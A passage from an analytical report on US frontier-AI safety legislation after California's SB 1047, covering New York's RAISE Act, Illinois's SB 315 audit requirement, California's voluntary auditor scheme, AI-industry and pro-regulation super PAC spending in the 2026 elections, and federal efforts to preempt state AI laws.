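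The sponsors improved on Hochul's first offer. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they reasonably believe one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. Developers must also describe "in detail" how they handle risks. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), the sponsors' own account, also points to a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and charge developers fees. California has no equivalent. Gounardes told City & State New York that New York now had "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said they had proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety".

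Gounardes had a fair claim at the time, but the faster deadline matters less than it seems because the amended law Hochul agreed to uses roughly SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The June text had also counted a model acting without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face under the June text, but probably not under the amended law.

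SB 53 both helped and hurt the sponsors in these talks. It let Hochul defend her signature by pointing to a law that another large Democratic state already had. eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025) quotes her saying that the RAISE Act built on California's framework to create "a unified benchmark". But SB 53 also gave her a ready-made, weaker alternative to the bill on her desk.

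The industry lobbied hard against the bill. Its sponsors say that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill or weaken it, but their release gives no breakdown, and winners often exaggerate the opposition they faced. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also reports that lobbying groups resisted the bill and promised more pressure. For Bores, that meant a super PAC campaign against his run for Congress.

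Newsom and Hochul faced similarly ambitious bills and ended up signing similarly modest laws. The difference was mainly procedural. Newsom could only sign or veto the final text of SB 1047, and his veto delayed a law by a year. Hochul avoided such a delay because she could rewrite New York's bill after it had passed. This makes it less risky for advocates to start with a demanding bill in New York than in California.

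### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois acted next, restoring audits of frontier developers, one of the provisions that California and New York had both dropped. Representative Daniel Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen, Democrats from the suburbs north of Chicago, sponsored the bill, SB 315. Didech had already included audits in an earlier bill that also covered chatbots, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The Daily Herald reported that SB 315 passed the House unanimously and that five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. The legislature approved it by late May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

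Most of Illinois's SB 315 comes from California's SB 53. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same measure of catastrophic risk (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the $3 million fine for repeat violations match New York's. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the law as "modeled after similar laws in California and New York".

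The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, also copies SB 53's weaknesses. It has the same definition of a critical safety incident and the same limited protection for whistleblowers. Anyone who found SB 53's reporting rules too narrow after the Hugging Face break-in will have the same complaint about the Illinois bill.

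The main addition is an annual audit. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. A developer that skips the audit can face the same fines as one that hides an incident.

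Under the version that passed the first chamber, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

The Illinois audit clause closely follows one that Bores and Gounardes put in the first version of the RAISE Act, which the bill lost three months later. Both texts give a newly qualifying developer at least 90 days before the duty begins, require the auditor to assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and require the lead auditor to sign the report to certify the results. SB 53 as signed has no audit, so SB 1047's audit requirement most likely reached the Illinois statute through the New York draft, which never became law in that form.

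Industry groups objected mainly to the audit. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that it was premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. In committee on 20 May, Ninia Linero of TechNet said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", the Springfield Business Journal reported.

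The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called this argument weak because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and a legal duty will create demand for auditors who don't yet exist. The center also described the audit as modest, since it mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework and doesn't assess whether the framework is any good.

The audit's modest scope answers much of TechNet's objection, but it also limits what the audit can achieve. The center quotes one published framework whose developer "may also solicit external expert input". A developer cannot break a promise like that, so an auditor has nothing to check. The law could even encourage vague commitments, because a company with precise ones is more likely to fail its audit. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason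 to be lenient, whatever the contract says about payment.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. This was a fairly small step for Anthropic, which had argued in 2024 that outside testing should become central to AI policy but that companies, governments and academics should develop it gradually. By June 2026 it wanted much more than Illinois required. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes an essay from that month in which Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's accompanying proposal suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would address the problem of developers paying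 their own auditors.

OpenAI had changed its position more, since it had opposed SB 1047. Its spokesperson told NBC News that SB 315 was "a thoughtful framework for frontier AI safety", according to anintent's *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits*. The same site, relying on another website, says that OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for catastrophes. It suggests that the company can accept audits because they are only a cost, while liability could threaten its existence. PulseAugur's *Illinois passes landmark AI safety law, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI wanted other states to pass similar laws so that the rules would be uniform.

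Neither site is a strong source, but the explanation fits the contents of the laws. SB 315 omits the parts of SB 1047 that could have cost a developer most, the ban on unsafe releases and the new liability for harm. For a company already subject to SB 53 and soon to the RAISE Act, a third law with nearly the same text added little expense beyond the audit.

OpenAI could also have got looser terms under a rival Illinois bill, SB 3444. According to the bill's text from the Illinois General Assembly, a developer with a suitable safety protocol could have satisfied some of its duties by accepting the European Union's code of practice or signing an agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had asked Newsom for almost the same arrangement in 2025. The version of SB 315 that passed its first chamber lets developers follow a federal rule instead of the state law only if the federal rule is about as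 strict and also requires independent audits.

### California's voluntary scheme

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on independent auditors, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney and AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, both Democrats. Neither bill requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, although the headlines made them sound much like the Illinois law.

SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency approve independent verification organisations with the expertise to assess the risks of AI systems. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the approval criteria. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework", and developers can legally ignore it. CIO Dive reported that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for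 their independence and integrity.

California reached this arrangement after several failed attempts to make audits compulsory, including one in SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found audit requirements in earlier versions of a bill on bias in healthcare AI and two bills on companion chatbots, and in a pending bill on automated decisions. Legislators removed some of the requirements, and Newsom vetoed one of the chatbot bills. By July 2026 no audit requirement for AI had become law in California. Audit requirements repeatedly failed in bills unrelated to catastrophic risk, so resentment of SB 1047 is a poor explanation for their removal from SB 53.

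The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups had offered a more practical explanation in a letter against AB 1405. They wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no standard procedures, no rules of professional conduct for auditors and too few resources for such complex work. The committee took this to mean that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

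SB 813 would help to create such a system, yet TechNet opposed it and the Chamber took an "oppose unless amended" position. The July version gave the work to a new seven-member commission, and the Chamber doubted that seven people could know enough to write standards for everything from healthcare to cybersecurity. The final law has no such commission. TechNet objected to adding another state scheme alongside similar proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. These groups are hard to satisfy, because they oppose compulsory audits on the grounds that there are no standards and also oppose a voluntary scheme for writing them.

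The advocates from 2024 had only a minor part in SB 813. Its sponsor, Fathom, had sponsored neither of Wiener's bills. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of SB 53's sponsors, promised support only if McNerney amended the bill. Encode wanted the legislature to appoint some of the commission's members, and he agreed to two such appointments, but the commission was later dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the bill's registered supporters in July, so their support for compulsory audits in Illinois does not show that they backed California's scheme.

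Under SB 1047, the same Government Operations Agency would have written rules for auditors, and developers would have had to undergo an annual audit. California has since adopted the provision for auditor rules but not the annual audit requirement. Wiener had predicted that audits would have to wait for the next governor, and he may still be right if he meant compulsory audits of frontier developers.

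The Californian scheme could be useful in Illinois, where the law requires competent auditors who follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Such standards hardly exist yet for frontier AI. California's criteria are due on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins. An Illinois developer could then choose a California-approved auditor, although neither law requires this.

The table follows the independent audit from one bill to the next.

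| Date | Bill | Audit of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | Compulsory every year from 2026; vetoed |
| March 2025 | RAISE Act as introduced | Compulsory every year |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act as passed | None |
| July 2025 | SB 53, earlier version | Compulsory every year from 2030 |
| September 2025 | SB 53 as signed | None |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act as agreed with Hochul | None |
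| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft in Congress | Compulsory twice a year |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory every year from 2028 |
| September 2026 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary |

The draft in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have the federal government license "independent verification organisations", a term SB 813 also uses. These organisations would check whether a developer had obeyed the law and whether its safety framework was adequate. The Illinois audit mostly does not assess the framework's adequacy.

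### Why these laws passed

SB 53 was the most important model for the final laws in New York and Illinois, though it was not the source of Illinois's audit requirement. Hochul proposed its text almost word for word, Illinois reused its definitions, and politicians in both states said they were building on California's law. This spared both legislatures most of the drafting and let them point out that large developers already had to follow similar rules.

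The groundwork laid in 2024 explains the audit better. Bores and Gounardes introduced a bill with most of SB 1047's central duties before any state had enacted a similar law, and part of their abandoned draft reappeared in Illinois. McNerney's office also says SB 813 enacts a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel, which resulted from the veto. The claim is fair, though McNerney had an obvious reason to associate his bill with Newsom's experts.

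Shared wording is limited evidence of the advocates' influence. Everyone in the debate had picked up terms from SB 1047, including people who wanted milder rules. SB 3444, the looser Illinois bill, also uses "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol". Nor does the wording show who brought New York's audit clause to Illinois, which could have been a campaigner who had worked on SB 1047 or a legislative lawyer looking for a precedent.

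The incidents of July 2026 came too late to affect SB 315, which Pritzker signed before the break-in at Hugging Face. They may have helped SB 813. McNerney said on the day of the signing that people had learned "just this week" how dangerous powerful AI systems could be. But the bill already had strong support, since the Senate had approved an earlier version by 31 to 7 before July. The scheme was also voluntary, so Newsom could have signed the bill without the incidents.

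The Illinois bill probably passed so easily because two of the leading developers supported it and the remaining opponents were trade groups complaining about one clause. This made it a much more comfortable vote for legislators than SB 1047. But the companies' preferences don't fully explain the bill's content, since an industry that wanted only uniform and mild rules would have had Illinois simply copy SB 53.

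The successes of 2026 also lack the strongest parts of SB 1047. Legislatures in California and New York both voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and both governors refused to let the ban become law. New York's vote came nine months after Newsom's veto, which is good evidence that the defeat had not scared legislators elsewhere away from the idea. But the defeat had not made governors more willing to accept it either.

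Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". If Congress and the courts leave the laws in place, the Illinois audit will matter outside Illinois too, because developers must post the audit reports on their websites. From 2028, Californians will be able to read independent audits of San Francisco companies, even though California does not require such audits.

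## Super PACs and the campaigns of Scott Wiener and Alex Bores

In August 2025, while SB 53 was awaiting its final votes, technology companies and investors launched two well-funded super PACs to elect politicians who would regulate AI lightly. SB 1047's opponents had no comparable groups and had relied on lobbyists, open letters and personal access to Newsom. The hardening reading implies that opponents would build permanent organisations like these and that legislators would become afraid to write AI safety laws. The 2026 elections were the first chance to see whether legislators had reason to be afraid.

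### What the industry built

Leading the Future is the larger of the two. Its first backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz and Conway had both campaigned against SB 1047.

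Leading the Future's launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), said its mission was to keep the United States ahead in AI and serve as the industry's "political and policy center of gravity". Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) reports that the network also promised to fight regulation it considered unnecessary. The news aggregator Particle News reports that it planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

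According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the network's main super PAC collects most of the money, while Think Big supports Democrats and American Mission supports Republicans. The network also includes a non-profit, Build American AI, which runs issue advertisements and doesn't have to name its donors. Build American AI campaigns for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

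Leading the Future's design comes from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake collected a huge sum, used it to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules, and gave generously to friendly politicians in both parties (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). In 2024 it spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Josh Vlasto, one of the two consultants who run Leading the Future, used to be Fairshake's spokesperson.

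Meta set up its own California super PAC, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on state candidates. Only $2.6 million of Meta's money is known to have gone into legislative races. Kimelman (2026) found in *Tech Giants are Spending more than Ever to Shape California Politics* that companies involved in AI and cryptocurrency spent $39 million to influence California politics in 2025.

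OpenAI also expanded its lobbying. Transformer, citing Politico, reports that in the year or so to August 2025, OpenAI hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with connections to Democrats, who run California. They included Chris Lehane, who, according to the same report, asked Newsom to soften SB 53. The hiring began around the time of the SB 1047 fight, but a company growing as fast as OpenAI would have hired lobbyists anyway.

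### How much money there was

Leading the Future announced totals of about $100 million at its launch, $125 million by early 2026, and more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The sums in its Federal Election Commission filings were much smaller. It had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

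Stan reports that Andreessen and Horowitz eventually gave $25 million each. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that Brockman and his wife gave half of the $50 million they had promised between them. These donors therefore supplied about $75 million. After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg article, put the network's spending at $54 million or more, and Stan reports that it had just over $20 million left, which also adds up to about $75 million. Some money may have gone through Build American AI, but a good part of the advertised $140 million probably never arrived.

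The announcements may still have influenced state legislators. A legislator deciding in early 2026 whether to write an AI safety bill would have heard about the $125 million but probably would not have checked the filings.

The network spent $27.38 million in primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Spending in primaries makes sense for a group with one narrow interest because few people vote in them, many candidates are unknown, and the primary winner in a safe district is nearly certain to go to Congress.

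### The campaign against Alex Bores

New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is one of those safe districts. Jerry Nadler was retiring after 34 years in Congress, and Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for his seat. Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, a month before Governor Hochul signed the act. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that it chose Bores because he had sponsored the act.

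Bores made AI central to his campaign. He proposed compulsory incident reports, independent safety tests for frontier models and emergency plans that might include a kill switch. In April he also proposed a tax on AI use and on shares in AI companies to pay people who lost work. Leading the Future, an AI industry group, ran advertisements attacking him on other issues, such as his old job at Palantir, a data company that works for the government, and donations from its employees. The group would presumably have used its case against the RAISE Act if it had thought that case would persuade Democratic voters.

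Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives most of the figures in this table.

| Spender | Aim | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8.1 million | Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans and others |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | Over $13 million | Public First, a network that supports AI regulation |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive |
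| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $2.5 million | AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement |
| Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million | His own fortune |

On 23 June 2026 Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly. With most votes counted, Lasher had 39 per cent and Bores 35. Lasher had once worked for Nadler and had been Hochul's director of policy, and both endorsed him. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and the lawyer George Conway also ran, according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*.

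Leading the Future got the result it wanted, and $8 million of attacks could easily have changed a race that ended four points apart. But Bores was behind before the attacks began. When Leading the Future entered the race, his chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10 per cent and Lasher's was 61 per cent. By the day before the vote, Bores's chance had risen to 31 per cent. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind. Polls in May put the gap at four points or less, and some showed him ahead.

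The attacks also brought Bores national press coverage and over $19 million of support from super PACs, most of which would probably have gone elsewhere if Leading the Future had ignored him. He might have done better in a quieter race, or he might have lost by 15 points as a little-known assemblyman. He also faced $10 million from Bloomberg, more than Leading the Future spent against him.

The industry did not gain an ally when Lasher beat Bores. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he supported a national moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" with an interest in the race that he wouldn't take direction from either.

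### Scott Wiener's race for Pelosi's seat

Sponsoring AI safety laws doesn't seem to have been enough to make a candidate a target of Leading the Future. Wiener would have been the most obvious target, since he had written both SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress in San Francisco, where many of the industry's leaders live. But after Bores's defeat, which came three weeks after San Francisco's primary, Transformer reported that Bores was still the only candidate the network had opposed. NDTV Profit's account of the network's campaigns in the whole election doesn't include one against Wiener either.

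Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported Wiener, according to UA.News. With about half the primary votes counted, Wiener led with 41.3 per cent, ahead of Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, with 28.6 per cent. Saikat Chakrabarti, a technology entrepreneur who had spent about $10 million of his own money, was third with 14.9 per cent, as SFist's *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot* (2026) reports.

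In California the top two primary candidates advance to the general election regardless of party, so in November Wiener faced another Democrat, Connie Chan, whom Nancy Pelosi had endorsed in May. Chan conceded on 4 November. KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* gives Wiener 55 per cent to Chan's 44, with about 57 per cent of the vote counted. Chan expected the gap to narrow considerably.

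Pelosi had opposed SB 1047, but there is no evidence that she endorsed Chan because of it. AI was a small part of the race. The candidates argued at length about Israel, according to JTA's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms*, and Wiener was best known for his work on housing and gay and transgender rights. His victory statement, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, listed AI after homes, health care, clean energy and trains.

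Wiener's win shows that SB 1047 had not ruined his political career. In 2024 he had made enemies of Conway, Andreessen Horowitz and much of San Francisco's main industry, and two years later he won a seat in Congress there by a comfortable margin. The win doesn't show that San Franciscans liked the bill, since they were not voting on it.

Leading the Future has not explained why it attacked Bores and left Wiener alone. One likely reason is that Wiener was a strong favourite, while Bores already looked likely to lose, so the network could claim credit for his defeat. Another is that it would have gained little by beating Wiener, because Chan had the unions' support and stood to his left, and so was unlikely to be easier on technology companies.

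### The price of sponsoring an AI safety law

Bores and Wiener are only two candidates, and they differed in many ways besides the money spent on them. A third sponsor of a state AI law, Manny Rutinel, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. NDTV Profit calls him an architect of Colorado's AI law, which is about consumer protection, not catastrophic risk, but the industry disliked it too. Two of the three sponsors won, and the other lost by a few points to an opponent who had been the favourite all along.

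That is a small loss so far, but Fairshake's method can work without beating every opponent, as long as other politicians remember one expensive example. Most state legislators don't have allies who can raise $19 million, and what they do next will show whether Bores became that example.

Early signs suggest that the campaign against Bores did not frighten legislators away from regulating AI. Illinois was among the four states where Leading the Future planned to start, yet the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously in the spring of 2026, when that campaign was well under way. California's two bills on auditors became law after Bores's defeat. These were fairly easy votes, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill and California's scheme is voluntary. Since the primary, no legislature has voted on a bill as demanding as SB 1047.

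Leading the Future's other results were less impressive than they look. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two races still undecided, but many were in safe seats and would have won without its help. Among competitive general-election races, the network spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where it backed the Republican, Darline Graham. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on her, according to Stan. Graham lost the heavily Republican state to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline."

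Some of the winning candidates the network backed may be of little use to it, since they have no legal obligation to a super PAC that helped them. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

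The public had also turned against the industry. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Sledge found that by late October the AI networks on both sides had together put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races. The campaign finance experts he spoke to thought the networks were avoiding attention. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear the voters more than "pro-AI spending". He works for a progressive advocacy group and would like his prediction to be true, but it fits what candidates said in public.

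Some of the donors grew reluctant to give more. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans for a second $25 million gift and called the affair "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe the staff's pressure on him. In October Conway said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

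The opponents did organise, as the hardening reading predicted, but their organisation may be less permanent than it looked in August 2025. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028. Two founders of a venture capital firm still support it, and it has $20 million, which is enough to campaign against several more state legislators.

The money can also help the industry by winning access to members of Congress. A federal law needs the approval of both houses and usually the president, so a few friendly members can often stop or weaken it. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. For a group that mostly wants to prevent strict rules, access to 41 senators, enough to block a bill, is more useful than a famous victory in Manhattan.

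### Anthropic and the money for regulation

Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. The network consists of a non-profit called Public First Action and three super PACs: Public First; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. By its own count, the network spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won.

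Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, as Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reports. Anthropic said it made the first gift because "vast resources" had gone to groups that opposed efforts to deal with the risks of AI, as quoted in Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. Journalists at first assumed the money would pay for election campaigns. Anthropic later said neither gift could be used to influence an election, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026).

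The gifts can still help the election campaigns indirectly. A non-profit of this type may spend money on elections as long as that isn't its main activity, which usually means keeping it below half of total spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly as much of other donors' money on candidates. It can also stop using their money for education.

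Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). The public knows much less about who gave the rest of the money. Another group, Guardrails Alliance, spent over $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana whom Leading the Future had backed, and both candidates lost.

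In the spring, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* suggested that Public First might be a "paper tiger" because it could not use Anthropic's first gift to influence elections. The New York primary proved that wrong, as supporters of regulation spent more than twice as much on Bores as Leading the Future spent against him. By November, Public First claimed a higher total than Leading the Future for the whole election, but the two totals were counted differently, so it's safer to call them roughly equal. Tech Influence Watch, which tracks only House and Senate races, counts $79 million from AI super PACs on both sides.

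So the advocates are not fighting a much richer opponent, at least in congressional elections. They had no comparable funding in 2024. They now have a believable answer for a legislator who asks in 2027 who will help when Leading the Future attacks, and that could matter more to a future candidate like Bores than open letters from scientists.

But this money is only partly political capital, because it lasts only as long as the donors keep giving. It also revives the suspicion that the advocates are the technology companies' stooges, which, according to Astral Codex Ten, the SB 1047 fight had removed. Lasher described Bores's supporters and attackers as two big AI companies with an unusual interest in the seat, and any Democrat who takes Public First's help can now expect the same remark.

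Both networks also avoid the subject of AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs helped at least seven congressional candidates in Texas with more than $2.8 million and ran advertisements that did not mention AI. Some of that money came from Public First's committees. Such advertisements can win a politician's gratitude, but they don't teach voters about AI safety or show the politician that voters care about it.

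### How far SB 1047 caused the spending

Several people and companies that opposed SB 1047 in 2024 funded or worked with the new organisations a year later. Andreessen Horowitz, which led the campaign against the bill, became Leading the Future's largest funder. Conway joined Leading the Future at its launch, and Meta built a super PAC specifically for California. Both houses had passed the bill and only the governor's veto had stopped it, so its opponents had good reason to want friendlier legislators.

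SB 1047 also indirectly influenced Leading the Future's choice of Bores as a target. He and Gounardes had copied much of the RAISE Act from SB 1047, and New York's legislature passed the act two months before the network launched. Without SB 1047, there might have been no RAISE Act for the network to oppose him over.

Still, the opponents had won in 2024 with their existing methods, and a win is not usually a reason to spend $75 million. Other things had also changed by August 2025. Five weeks after Newsom's veto, Sherrod Brown lost his seat, and Fairshake got much of the credit for the most pro-cryptocurrency Congress ever elected. Leading the Future then copied Fairshake's design and hired its former spokesperson. State legislators were also introducing hundreds of AI bills that had nothing to do with AI safety, so an investor who wanted to stop them would have had reason to act even without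 SB 1047.

The industry had also become rich enough to do this easily. Its money funds both sides, since AI companies' employees gave more than $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign and Anthropic is by far Public First's best-known donor. An industry that expects this much money and government regulation will sooner or later fund politicians, as banks and drug companies did long before.

The founders of Leading the Future talked publicly about American leadership, competition with China and unnecessary regulation. Those themes would apply equally well to SB 1047, the RAISE Act or several hundred other bills, so they don't show whether SB 1047 led the founders to start the super PAC. The bill probably influenced who joined and where the group looked for targets, but a similar group would very likely have existed without it.

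Fairshake's record since then should worry anyone who copied it. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent another $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate in 2026, but this time he won.

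## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Preemption means a higher level of government bars or overrides the laws of a lower one. A single clause in an act of Congress could cancel SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit at once, and spare AI companies from fighting similar bills in each state. If the SB 1047 fight made the industry more determined to stop AI safety laws, as the hardening reading claims, its lobbying in Washington should show it.

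### Calls for a federal law in 2024

During the SB 1047 debate, opponents mostly asked for a federal law instead, and did not usually ask Congress to forbid state laws. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in a letter to Wiener on 21 August (OpenAI, 2024) that only a "clear federal framework" would keep the United States ahead of China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The next day the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal efforts.

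Zoe Lofgren had already reminded Wiener that her committee in Congress had jurisdiction over AI. After the veto she said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) quotes a reminder to the bill's congressional opponents that they had offered federal work as the alternative to SB 1047. Congress did not produce that alternative. Its next big proposal on the subject was to stop states from regulating AI, with no federal regulation to replace state laws.

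### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

In May 2025 Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill. The moratorium covered laws already in force and applied to "automated decision systems" as well as AI models. The committee approved the bill 30 to 24 along party lines, according to The Markup's *Congress Moves to Cut Off States’ AI Regulations* (2025), and the House then passed it.

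Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls the moratorium the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Trump's advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also pushed for it. Guthrie said it would resolve a patchwork of state rules. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas compared the proposal to Congress's 1998 moratorium on internet taxes, which he thought had been crucial to the early web (Tech Policy Press' *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*).

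Supporters of the moratorium argued that it would not leave people unprotected. Thierer, who testified to Guthrie's committee, said that civil rights law, product recalls and ordinary lawsuits could already deal with harms from AI. That is partly true, but most of those remedies come after somebody has been hurt, which is a poor way to deal with a catastrophe. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the moratorium, said in NOTUS's *House Republicans Want to Block States From Regulating AI* that he hoped Congress would pass a comprehensive law in "months, not years". Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026) reports that he later said the federal government had to go first and decide which matters to leave to the states. But Congress can override a state law whenever it likes, and *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary on the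 forum LessWrong, asked why it couldn't wait until a state law caused trouble.

The main arguments for the moratorium did not depend on SB 1047, which had never become law. Meta's support connects the moratorium to the 2024 fight over the bill, and California was an obvious target because it had passed more AI laws than any other state. But legislators in 45 states had considered nearly 600 AI bills that year. The moratorium would also have suspended rules on software that sorts job applications, which was not necessary to prevent another SB 1047.

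In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that it would undermine state laws on privacy and children's safety online. She and Cruz agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some of those laws, but only if the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics said this condition would make the exemptions nearly worthless, and Blackburn abandoned the deal. Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with even Cruz voting for removal. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* identifies the one senator who voted against removal as Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the whole budget bill.

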